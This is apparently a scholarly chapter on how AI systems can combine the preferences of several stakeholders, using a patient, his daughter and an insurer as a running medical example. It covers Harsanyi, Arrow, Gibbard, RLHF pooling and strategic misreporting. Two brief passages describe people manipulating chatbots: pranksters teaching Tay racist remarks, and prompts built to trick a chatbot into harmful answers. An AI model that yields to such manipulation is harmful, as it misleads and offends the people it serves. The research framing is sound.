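Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the assistance game to N people, each with a private reward function that the machine does not know. The machine combines their rewards with a *social welfare function*, W, a rule that turns the utilities of several people into one score for each option. W might be the sum of everyone's utilities, with or without weights, or the utility of whoever fares worst. A system that is uncertain about the utilities chooses the option a with the highest expected score:

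E[W(U₁(a), U₂(a), …, U_N(a))]

The system takes this average over a joint prior, which gives the probability of each combination of utilities that the stakeholders might have.

If W is a weighted sum and no more evidence is coming, the system needs only one thing from the joint prior, each person's average utility for each option, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A rule that protects the worst-off also requires information about how people's utilities are related. Suppose medical care is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8 to the patient, and likewise to his daughter. Each has an average utility of 0.5, but the expected utility of whichever of them fares worse depends on how their utilities are correlated.

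| Father's and daughter's utilities | Expected sum | Expected utility of the worse-off | Value of asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Always opposite | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last column shows why the system needs the joint prior even for a weighted sum if it can still ask questions. Suppose another treatment has a known total of 1.1, so the system would choose it over medical care, which averages 1.0. If father and daughter always agree, the father's answer reveals whether medical care has a total of 0.4 or 1.6. Half the time it is 1.6, and switching to medical care gains 0.5. If they always disagree, medical care has a total of 1.0 whatever he answers, so asking him gains nothing.

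Surveys can supply part of such a prior. In an example from *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion* (Neslo and Cooke, 2011), people rank 17 health states in overlapping groups of five. A program then searches for the distribution of utility functions that best reproduces their rankings. To learn how the utilities of patients and relatives correlate, researchers would also have to question them in pairs.

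Neslo and Cooke model the distribution of stakeholders' preferences but do not combine them into a single utility function. They see no reason to believe that a group has such a function, and call the search for one "a fool's errand". Anyone who wants a recommendation for the whole group has to construct one, and the best-known argument about how to do so comes from the economist John Harsanyi.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

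Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about a fixed group of people and options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of the options fits expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, of what is better or worse for the group, also fits expected utility theory.
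3. If one option is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Under these assumptions, the overall ranking must follow the sum of the individuals' utilities, once each person's utilities are on a suitable scale.

The third assumption implies that two options that give everybody the same utilities must tie overall, so the overall score can depend only on those utilities. The other two assumptions imply that tossing a coin between two options gives each person the average of their utilities for the two, and gives the group the average of the two overall scores. Only a weighted sum of the utilities, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, always behaves like this.

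A rule that protects the worst-off therefore has to break one of the assumptions. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving the bed to either patient leaves the other at 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5. If the rule scores an option by the lower of the two expected utilities, the coin toss scores 0.5 although both of its results score 0, which breaks the second assumption. If the rule scores each result by the lower of the two utilities and then averages, the coin toss scores 0 and ranks below a treatment that gives both patients 0.4 for certain. Both patients would prefer the coin toss, so this breaks the third assumption.

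Some critics would rather give up the second assumption, that an overall ranking has to fit expected utility theory, than the rule. Greaves cites Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who doubt this assumption. Many people think tossing a coin for the bed is fairer than giving it to one patient outright, but both options have a total of 1 when the system adds utilities with equal weights.

The three assumptions do not determine which weights to use. Equal weights, half weight for the payer, and double weight for the patient all satisfy the theorem, but each leads to a different treatment recommendation.

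Harsanyi's second argument treats everyone equally. He asked what a rational, self-interested person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group, and concluded that they would maximise average utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but expected the person to protect the worst-off. Harsanyi's argument is hard to apply to the payer, because an insurance company has no life that the person could imagine leading.

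### Sen's objection

Utilitarianism is the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being. Harsanyi believed that his theorems supported it, but according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen thought them hardly relevant to social ethics. As Greaves presents Sen's objection, the numbers added up in the theorem represent how people rank gambles, and nobody has shown that they measure well-being. According to *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005), Sen's view is that expected utility theory establishes only an order, whereas a utilitarian needs to know how much larger one gain is than another.

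The patient interviewed earlier gave dependent survival a utility of 0.75 in the standard gamble and 0.5 in the time trade-off. Suppose a second patient gives it 0.5 in both, and a hospital can restore only one of them from dependence to full health. Each would gain 0.5 by the time trade-off, but by the standard gamble the first would gain only 0.25 and the second 0.5. A system that adds up standard-gamble utilities would therefore treat the second patient. The first would be left dependent because she dislikes gambling, which seems a poor reason not to treat her.

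Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that well-being was never a separate, exact quantity that his utilities could fail to measure. Before decision theory, she says, people could judge that one life was better for someone than another, but "well-being" had no settled scale. Harsanyi proposed one, and she thinks the remaining dispute is about what the word "well-being" means.

The hospital still has to choose a measure before it can decide whom to treat, even if she is right about the word. Harsanyi's theorem applies only to utilities that predict people's choices between gambles, so it doesn't support adding up time trade-off values unless they match those utilities.

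### Why full knowledge of each person is not enough

If a system knew what every stakeholder would choose in every possible situation, including between gambles, it could work out each person's utilities, but not the unit in which to measure them. If the function U describes the payer's choices, so does aU + b, for any positive a and any b. Changing b adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't affect which total is highest. Changing a alters how much the payer counts, and in the table that was enough to replace comfort care with medical care as the option with the highest total. The payer would make the same choices whatever a was, so observing those choices can't reveal the right value.

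Stretching everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, as the table does, nearly doubles the patient's influence, because his original scores ran only from 0.12 to 0.63. It also makes the result depend on which options are listed. For example, a doctor might mention an experimental treatment that costs far more than the others. If the patient and his daughter each give it 0.5, and the payer places it as far below medical care as medical care is below comfort care, the payer's scores for surgery, medical care and comfort care become 0.7, 0.5 and 1. Adding this treatment, which nobody would choose, changes the recommendation to medical care, which now has the highest total at 2.1, compared with 1.7 for surgery, 1.7 for comfort care and 1.0 for the new treatment.

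In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume instead that each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. This too is a convention about how much each person counts, and it depends on which options are listed.

How a system must compare people's utilities depends on its rule for combining them. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes differences in utility from levels of utility. Adding up utilities requires comparing differences, for instance whether the patient would gain more from having surgery instead of medical care than his daughter would lose. A rule that protects the worst-off person needs a comparison of levels to establish who that is. In the original table, this rule leaves all the options tied, because each is somebody's worst and scores 0.

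Harsanyi pointed out that people compare others' utilities all the time, for instance when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He supposed that the same psychological laws explain everybody's utilities, once differences in upbringing, genes and experience are taken into account. People know little about these laws and will make significant mistakes, especially about those from very different backgrounds, but he denied that this makes the comparisons meaningless. Ng also defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive.

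These proposals would give a system more information than choices alone, but they do not remove the need for a value judgement. If a test showed that the father would feel surgery's advantages as strongly as his daughter would feel its risks, somebody would still have to decide whether equally strong feelings should count equally. Most people would probably agree that they should for a father and daughter. The payer has no feelings to measure, so its scores need a different interpretation.

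The system could replace the payer's scores with the health that its money would buy for other patients. Suppose medical care costs £30,000 more than comfort care, and the health service would otherwise get a QALY for every £15,000. If the system chooses medical care, other patients lose two QALYs, which it can compare with the QALYs that this patient gains. This comparison counts a year in full health as 1 for everyone, a defensible convention that doesn't come from evidence about what people prefer.

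### Voting on the same options

A system could avoid comparing utilities by using only each stakeholder's ranking:

- Patient: surgery, medical care, comfort care
- Daughter: medical care, comfort care, surgery
- Payer: comfort care, surgery, medical care

The patient and the payer prefer surgery to medical care, the patient and his daughter prefer medical care to comfort care, and the daughter and the payer prefer comfort care to surgery. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever treatment the hospital chooses, two of the three stakeholders would prefer the same alternative.

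The order of voting then decides the result. If the stakeholders first choose between surgery and medical care, and then between the winner and comfort care, they end up with comfort care. If they first choose between medical care and comfort care, they end up with surgery, and if they first choose between comfort care and surgery, they end up with medical care.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a consistent overall ranking of three or more options. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

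- *Unrestricted rankings*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *Unanimity*: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence*: the overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Designers can escape the theorem, but each way out gives something up.

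| Way out | What it gives up | Result for the three stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the patient's ranking | No dictator | Surgery |
| Vote on each pair | A consistent overall ranking | A circle |
| Give 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place | Independence | A three-way tie |
| Follow a fixed protocol | Unanimity | Whatever the protocol specifies |
| Rule out some rankings | Unrestricted rankings | No result, because the payer's ranking is ruled out |
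| Add up utilities | Using rankings alone | Depends on the scales |

Ruling out some rankings prevents a circle when people agree on how to order the options, for instance from most to least aggressive treatment, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The patient and his daughter fit this pattern. The payer does not, because it ranks medical care, the middle option, last. If the payer had ranked medical care second, medical care would have beaten both alternatives and there would have been no circle.

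If the patient has the authority to decide, as the supporters of patient choice argued, following his ranking makes him a "dictator" in Arrow's sense. This breaks Arrow's condition against dictators, but few people would want to impose that condition on a patient's own treatment. The theorem is a bigger problem for decisions that belong to a group, such as which treatments a health service should fund. With only two options, as in the original surgery case, majority voting meets all four conditions if ties are allowed.

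### When data from different people are pooled

Designers sometimes combine preferences without meaning to. Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which many people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to score answers from their choices. The model usually receives the comparisons together, without information about who made each one. A hospital might pool comparisons of treatments in the same way.

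Such a model fits one utility function to everyone's choices, with random mistakes of the Boltzmann kind described earlier. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the comparisons come from people who want different things, the model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others. Ranking by Borda count is equivalent to the voting rule that gives points for places. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

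The Borda count does not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60% of patients in the surgery case have a u of 0.55 and 40% have a u of 0.95. The first group slightly prefers surgery, by 0.655 to 0.6125, while the second strongly prefers medical care, by 0.9125 to 0.695. Surgery wins 60% of the comparisons, so the model scores it higher, even though medical care has the higher average expected utility, at 0.73 compared with 0.67. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for poorer students because most of its users are well off.

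An extra option can also reverse the order of the others. Suppose 60% of patients rank surgery first, medical care second and comfort care third, and the other 40% rank medical care first, comfort care second and surgery third. Surgery wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its Borda count is 60%. Medical care wins 40% against surgery and 100% against comfort care, an average of 70%. The model therefore ranks medical care above surgery, but it would rank surgery higher if comfort care were not an option.

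Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their average utility if people's utilities vary around that average like random noise of the same kind for every option. That is unlikely for treatments such as surgery, which some patients strongly want and others strongly fear. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are. To recover it, a hospital would have to record who made each comparison or ask questions that measure how strongly people feel.

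Their partial remedy is a model that estimates a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on each half separately, differences between the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in its utility estimates. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, which correctly indicated a hidden difference in how people had judged the answers. A hospital could run the same check on comparisons by patients and relatives. If the figure were low, the hospital would have reason to suspect that something was missing from the data, but it could not tell from the figure who wanted what.

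The estimated ranges can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer near the bottom of its range and tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. With this scoring, a second version of their model rated the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained in the standard way. Scoring treatments this way would count against any option that one group strongly dislikes, much as a rule that protects the worst-off would.

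### When stakeholders disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but a patient and his daughter may not. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) studied machines that act for several people with different beliefs. It looked for a *Pareto optimal* plan, one where no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. It found that the machine generally has to give more weight over time to the people whose beliefs better predicted what it observed, instead of keeping the weights fixed.

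Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this with a cake in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If their robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second plan, which is a bet on the cake's colour. A robot that always gave their interests the same fixed weights could not carry it out.

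In the rule given by *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), the machine multiplies each person's weight by a factor proportional to the probability that person had assigned to what happened. Suppose a patient and his daughter start with equal weights, and he gives a test an 80% chance of a good result while she gives it 20%. After a good result, his interests count four times as much as hers. If they make the same predictions for a second test and it also has a good result, his interests count 16 times as much as hers, which gives him 94% of the total weight.

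Two business partners might accept this arrangement because each expects to win. It is much harder to defend in a hospital, where the daughter's interests would almost cease to count because she had been pessimistic about two tests. The plan may also leave the people who agreed to it worse off. If the cake is actually equally likely to be red or green, the bet is worth only 15 to each, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

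Greaves reports an objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say on their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. A treatment recommender could therefore use the best medical probabilities for everybody and take only the utilities from the stakeholders. Its weights would then stay fixed, but it would sometimes reject a plan that everyone favours, as it would reject Alice and Bob's bet. That seems acceptable when their agreement depends on beliefs that cannot both be right, as long as the system explains the odds and the patient can still refuse. Desai and colleagues tested their own method only with a simple program in a simple environment.

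### Weights for sharing kidneys

In one medical case, researchers have gone from surveying people's preferences to building a working algorithm that combines them. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and often finds several equally large sets. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked the public how to choose between them.

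The researchers first asked 100 people online what a policy for allocating kidneys should take into account. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs, choosing which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each type of patient, with much the same model as is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

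| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
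| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

These scores measure how often people choose one patient over another. The model predicts that 1/(1 + 0.236), or about 81%, of choices between the top two types would favour the first. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not mean saving the first type is more than four times as important as saving the second. They never asked people to choose between saving two patients of one type and three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps.

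The researchers simulated five years of a kidney exchange 20 times. The algorithm matched about 62% of the pairs of patients and donors with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the algorithm matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types were hard to match, such as those in which the patient had type O. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, hardly changed the results. The order of the eight types therefore mattered far more than the exact numbers, so the researchers largely avoided having to compare how much each patient would gain.

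However, the order comes from pooled comparisons, and describing a ninth type of patient might have changed it. The participants were also judging strangers and had nothing to lose. A survey of kidney patients aged 70 might have produced a different order. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a demonstration and do not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. For that, they would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part. Since then, *Who Gets the Kidney?* has put similar choices to language models.

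A treatment recommender could rank treatments by the patient's own utilities and use his daughter's preferences only as a tie-break, when two treatments scored almost the same for him. If his u were 0.6, surgery and medical care would score 0.66 and 0.65, and her preference for medical care could reasonably decide between them without anyone comparing her utilities with his. The designers would still have to decide how close counts as a tie. If they set the limit at 0.01, the recommender would choose surgery for a patient who scored 0.02 higher with it, however much worse that was for his daughter.

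## What happens when stakeholders gain by misreporting

The totals for the father, his daughter and the payer assumed that all three gave honest scores. With equal weights, comfort care beat medical care by 1.7 to 1.6. Suppose the father, who scored comfort care at 0, knows this and reports medical care as 1 instead of 0.6. The total for medical care rises to 2.0, and the system recommends it. Any report above 0.7 would have been enough. By his honest scores, he gets a treatment worth 0.6 to him instead of one worth 0.

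His daughter gains too, because medical care is her favourite. The payer's score falls from 1 to 0, and the true total falls from 1.7 to 1.6. But if the patient reports medical care as 0.8, the payer can misreport too, giving surgery 1 instead of 0.4. Surgery then wins with 2.0, so the payer avoids the most expensive treatment. The daughter, who dreads surgery, now has a reason to exaggerate as well.

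A false report can also do harm after the decision. This patient's u is 0.3, but his report rates medical care as highly as surgery, which implies a u of about 0.615. If the system keeps that wrong figure and he later needs an operation that is worth having only if u is below 0.5, the system will advise him against the operation.

### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that only very restrictive rules give nobody a reason to misreport. His theorem covers any procedure that picks one outcome based on what several people do, such as voting, giving scores or showing what they want.

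A person has a *dominant strategy* if one course of action serves them at least as well as any other, whatever everybody else does. Gibbard showed that a procedure that leaves nothing to chance can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, only if one person decides alone or there are at most two possible outcomes.

The patient has no dominant strategy when the system adds up scores. His exaggeration worked because comfort care was ahead. If the payer had given surgery 0.9 instead of 0.4, surgery would have come first with 1.9 under honest scores, and the patient would have lost his favourite treatment by reporting medical care as 1. He therefore has to guess what the others will report. An insurer that has handled thousands of cases can probably guess better than a patient who faces the choice once.

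Adding up utilities is one way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, but it does not avoid Gibbard's theorem, because people can misreport their utilities as easily as their rankings.

If the patient decides alone, he can ask for surgery and get it. When several stakeholders score only two options, surgery and medical care, each does best by giving their favourite 1 and the other 0. This strategy is dominant, but it hides how strongly they feel, so adding the scores amounts to taking a majority vote.

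Procedures that use chance are hardly more attractive. According to Fickinger and colleagues, Gibbard extended his result to them in 1978. The only ones under which nobody gains by lying are lotteries over simpler procedures, each of which either lets one person choose or has only two possible outcomes. A hospital could draw a stakeholder's name and follow that person's choice, or draw two treatments and hold a vote between them. With these three stakeholders, either method gives each treatment a one-in-three chance. Few patients would want a draw to determine their treatment.

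### The assistance game with several people

Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's theorem to machines that learn preferences by watching people. Unlike in the one-person game, the machine maximises everyone's combined reward while each person pursues their own, so people may have a reason to mislead it.

The people act first, which demonstrates what they want, and then the machine acts on what it has inferred. Each person's payoff is

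α × (reward from their own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the machine does later)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. It rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the machine acts afterwards.

Suppose the patient could try a treatment as his demonstration. Trying surgery is honest and worth 1 to him, but it leads the machine to choose comfort care, which is worth 0. Trying medical care is worth only 0.6, but it leads the machine to choose medical care, which is worth another 0.6. His payoff is therefore α if he is honest and 0.6 if he misleads the machine, so he gains by misleading it whenever α is below 0.6.

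When α is 0, a demonstration is only a message, and Gibbard's theorem applies directly. The same problem remains when α is very small, because what a person sacrifices in the demonstration counts for less than what they gain from the machine's choice. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns demonstrations into the machine's behaviour, and it is deterministic if it doesn't use chance. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that for small enough α, a deterministic mechanism gives everyone a dominant strategy only if one person dictates the result or the machine has only two possible courses of action.

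This means that under any other deterministic rule, some people with some preferences will have to consider what the others are doing before they decide what to show the machine. It does not follow that most people will mislead it.

### How exaggeration works

Suppose two patients share a hospital room, and a program sets the temperature to the average of what each chooses on a trial night. One wants 22°C and the other 18°C, so honest choices give 20°C. If the first patient chooses 26°C instead, the average is the 22°C she wants.

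Fickinger and colleagues tested a more complicated version of this in a 5-by-6 *gridworld*, a simulated grid of squares. The squares had three features, which two simulated people valued differently. Each person demonstrated one path, and a program used inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain both paths. It then planned a path for a robot. The program matched the average features of the demonstrations, much as the thermostat matched the average temperature.

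The second person valued the first two features and did not care about the third. When the first person valued only the first feature, the second person did best by taking the path she really preferred. When the first person valued only the third feature, the researchers found a misleading path that served the second person better. She had a reason to mislead the program only when the two people wanted different things.

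In a second paper, from December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find the best misleading path for this kind of program, so a designer can't rely on the calculation being too hard. The calculation does require knowing what the others will demonstrate. A patient would rarely know that, but an insurer with records of earlier cases might.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

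### Making it costly to mislead

The patient who wants 22°C has to sleep at 26°C to mislead the thermostat. If the trial lasts a month and the program then sets the temperature for one night, she is better off choosing honestly.

Fickinger and colleagues' first paper studies this using a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of repeated choice between options. Here, people take turns choosing an option, and each receives their own reward from it. The machine observes their choices but not their rewards. After everyone has had T turns, the machine makes one final choice.

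If the father could take part in such a game, he would lose 0.4 in value each time he chose medical care instead of surgery. The machine's final choice can't be worth more than 1 to him. In the general result, R is the value of a person's favourite option, Δ is the gap between it and the next best, and T is the number of turns. If T is greater than R/((1 − γ)Δ), choosing the favourite in less than a share γ of turns is always worse than honesty. With R = 1, Δ = 0.4 and more than 25 turns, the father would always do worse than honesty if he chose surgery less than 90% of the time.

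Fewer turns are enough if the machine counts each person's most frequent choice as one vote. To change his vote, the father would have to choose something else about half the time, so honesty is his best strategy once T exceeds 2R/Δ, which is five turns for him. His daughter needs seven, because her gap is only 0.3. This rule has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes. But the number of turns needed grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so the rule works badly for people who can hardly choose between their two best options.

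Requiring even one demonstration can deter misreporting. If the three stakeholders vote for their favourites, they tie, and a random tie-break is worth an average of 0.533 to the father. If he votes for medical care instead, it wins and is worth 0.6 to him. But if he first had to live through medical care instead of surgery, he would lose 0.4 to gain 0.067. According to the second paper, with three voters and three options, a voter can gain by changing their vote for a third of all possible preferences when voting without a demonstration, and for a ninth when the demonstration matters as much as the result.

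The second paper generalises this to what it calls a *collegial* mechanism, in which people earn enough of the total reward through their own actions. Let β be the weight a person gives to the demonstration, where the machine's later actions have a weight of 1. Everyone has a dominant strategy under every mechanism if β exceeds the largest possible reward divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one. For the three stakeholders, this threshold is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In the gridworld, the second person became honest only when β was above 100, and both people's total reward then rose significantly.

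So the condition keeps people honest by making the machine's later actions matter much less than what people do for themselves. That could work for a robot that helps with a small part of a shared job, but a treatment recommender influences the most important choice in the case, so its designers could hardly meet the condition.

Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. Suppose one patient scores three options 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another scores them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither patient ever chooses it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a machine that rewards people only the first time they choose each option, so that they work down their lists and reveal their full rankings. They prove a limit on how far the machine's choices can fall short of the best total, but it must sometimes choose at random.

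### Costs and payments in medicine

Most of what a recommender learns about a patient's values comes from conversation. Patients give up almost nothing by answering a question, so α is close to 0 and Gibbard's theorem applies in full. Consenting to surgery has enormous consequences, but the patient does it only once and cannot repeat it to prove a preference. Afterwards, the recommender has no similar choice left to make.

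Repeated demonstrations fit long-term care better. Someone with migraine may try several drugs for months each. A daughter who says she could look after her father might do so for two weeks before the family decides, and the hospital would learn more from that than from asking her. But a migraine patient choosing a drug for herself seldom has a reason to mislead anyone unless somebody else is paying. And the two weeks would be harder for a daughter with a job and small children than for one without them, even if both were equally willing.

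Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which Fickinger and colleagues mention, each person pays for the loss their scores cause the others. When the father exaggerates, the recommendation changes from comfort care to medical care, and the combined score of his daughter and the payer falls from 1.7 to 1.0. He would pay the equivalent of 0.7 for a gain of 0.6, so he would do better by telling the truth.

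But even honest people may have to pay. Without the daughter's scores, surgery would win. Her honest scores change the result to comfort care and lower the combined score of the other two from 1.4 to 1.0, so she owes 0.4. Few hospitals would charge a daughter for saying she was afraid of losing her father. The method also assumes that money is worth the same to everyone, but a payment that a rich family would hardly notice could ruin a poor one. The second paper sets payments aside and notes a similar problem with voting systems in which people pay to express stronger preferences.

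### Doctors who misreport to insurers

Some doctors already misreport to get their patients treated. Wynia (2000), in *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, analysed a 1998 postal survey of a random sample of American doctors, 720 of whom replied (64%). Of these, 39% said that in the previous year they had "sometimes" or more often used at least one of three tactics to get an insurer to cover care: exaggerating how ill a patient was, changing the diagnosis on the bill, or reporting signs or symptoms that the patient did not have. According to the AAFP, the American family doctors' association, 10% had used the third tactic.

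*Doctors Say They Deceive Insurers to Help Patients*, a news report on the survey, says that 37% of doctors had patients who at least sometimes asked them to deceive insurers. Wynia found that the odds of using the tactics were 2.4 times as high among doctors who had received such requests, and 1.7 times as high among those who felt short of time with patients.

Penalties for lying did not seem to deter doctors much, since those who worried more about prosecution for fraud used the tactics about as often as the others. This is weak evidence against penalties, because doctors who cheat have more reason to worry, which could hide a deterrent effect. The survey is also old, and because it relies on doctors admitting to deception, the true figure in 1998 may have been higher.

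Of the doctors who used these tactics, 54% said they did so more often than five years earlier, and Wynia expected tighter rules to encourage more of it. Suppose an insurer pays for a scan if the doctor rates a patient's pain at 7 or more, and many doctors add two points. If the insurer then raises the minimum to 9, it would no longer pay for a scan for a patient whose doctor honestly reports an 8. A program trained on the insurer's records would also learn from the inflated ratings.

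### Heart transplants and treatments that raise priority

In October 2018 the United States replaced its three levels of priority for adults waiting for a heart with six, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient's status depends partly on the treatment they are receiving, because sicker patients usually need more support. A balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart, could qualify a patient for status 2. In 2016, people commenting on the proposal had warned that hospitals would use the pumps to raise their patients' priority.

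*Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023) reports that the share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the change to nearly 40% after. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* (Chung, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that hospitals also listed fewer patients on heart-strengthening drugs than expected.

In the year after the change, the use of temporary heart pumps and similar devices for patients with severe heart failure and shock rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centres but stayed at about 24% in other hospitals, which makes it less likely that doctors had come to prefer the pumps for purely medical reasons. Carmack adds that patients who qualified for status 2 with a balloon pump had a risk of death closer to that of status 3 patients. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that patients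 with certain heart muscle diseases and congenital heart disease also seemed to reach status 2 through balloon pumps, although these pumps do not generally benefit them.

Inserting a pump is a burdensome way to demonstrate need, since the procedure is invasive. However, Carmack cites a study in which patients with status 2 waited a median of six days for a transplant. If an unnecessary pump lowers a patient's expected utility by 0.02 and higher priority raises it by 0.10, a doctor who cares only about that patient will insert the pump. The harm is then too small to prevent the misleading signal.

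The new system may still have been an improvement. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-priority patients before and after the change, excluding those on machines that do the work of the heart and lungs. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%, and the average wait fell from 71 days to 19. Three-year survival after transplant hardly changed. Some of the fall in deaths may have come from hospitals moving less sick patients into the high-priority group, so we can't tell from these figures how much the new rules helped.

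The transplant network responded with a rule, approved in December 2023, that usually requires hospitals to show that drugs have failed before a balloon pump can qualify a patient for status 2. Based on what hospitals had recorded, Carmack estimates that 65–83% of the 2,206 earlier listings with a balloon pump would not have met this requirement. The rule also covers pumps that doctors thread into the heart through a blood vessel, in case hospitals switched to those.

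Many hospitals had already switched by the time the rule took effect in September 2025. Colvin, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that the number of transplant recipients with a balloon pump fell from 952 in 2021 to 791 in 2024, while the number with an Impella, a pump of this other type, grew from four to 1,103. Some of that growth reflects changes in how the network recorded devices.

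Hospitals can also ask for an exception by arguing that a patient is as urgent as others with a higher status. The patient gets the higher status immediately, and a regional board reviews the request later. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined requests for 11,508 patients listed between October 2018 and May 2025, about 38% of all adults who joined the list. Of these patients, 3,007 (26.1%) received a heart before the board had received the request.

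The boards approved 96.9% of requests, but 174 patients received a heart on the basis of a request that a board later denied. Ahn and colleagues had data on the offers for 163 of those hearts, and estimate that they could have gone to 11,374 other candidates. Each heart could have helped only one person, so far fewer candidates lost a transplant. Within six weeks, 163 of the passed-over candidates had died or become too ill for a transplant, though some might have done so anyway. A denial does not prove that a hospital was dishonest, since doctors can disagree about how urgent a case is.

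Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before patients gain priority. A board can compare a hospital's claim with blood tests and other measurements, but it cannot test whether a patient values dependent survival at 0.3 or 0.6, so it would not catch the father who exaggerated his score for medical care. If patients could choose among the treatments the payer has agreed to fund, as proposed earlier, he would have no reason to exaggerate. His doctor might then exaggerate his illness to get another treatment funded, but the payer could check that claim against his medical records.

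## What values current medical AI systems act on

Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age but has no known disease. His growth hormone level is slightly low by the American standard and normal by the standard of many other countries. Two years of daily injections might add two centimetres to his adult height or nothing at all, with a small risk of side effects. The researchers told GPT-4 to consider the case as the treating doctor, then as the insurance company, then as the boy's parents. Given the same medical facts, GPT-4 weighed the risks and benefits differently in each role.

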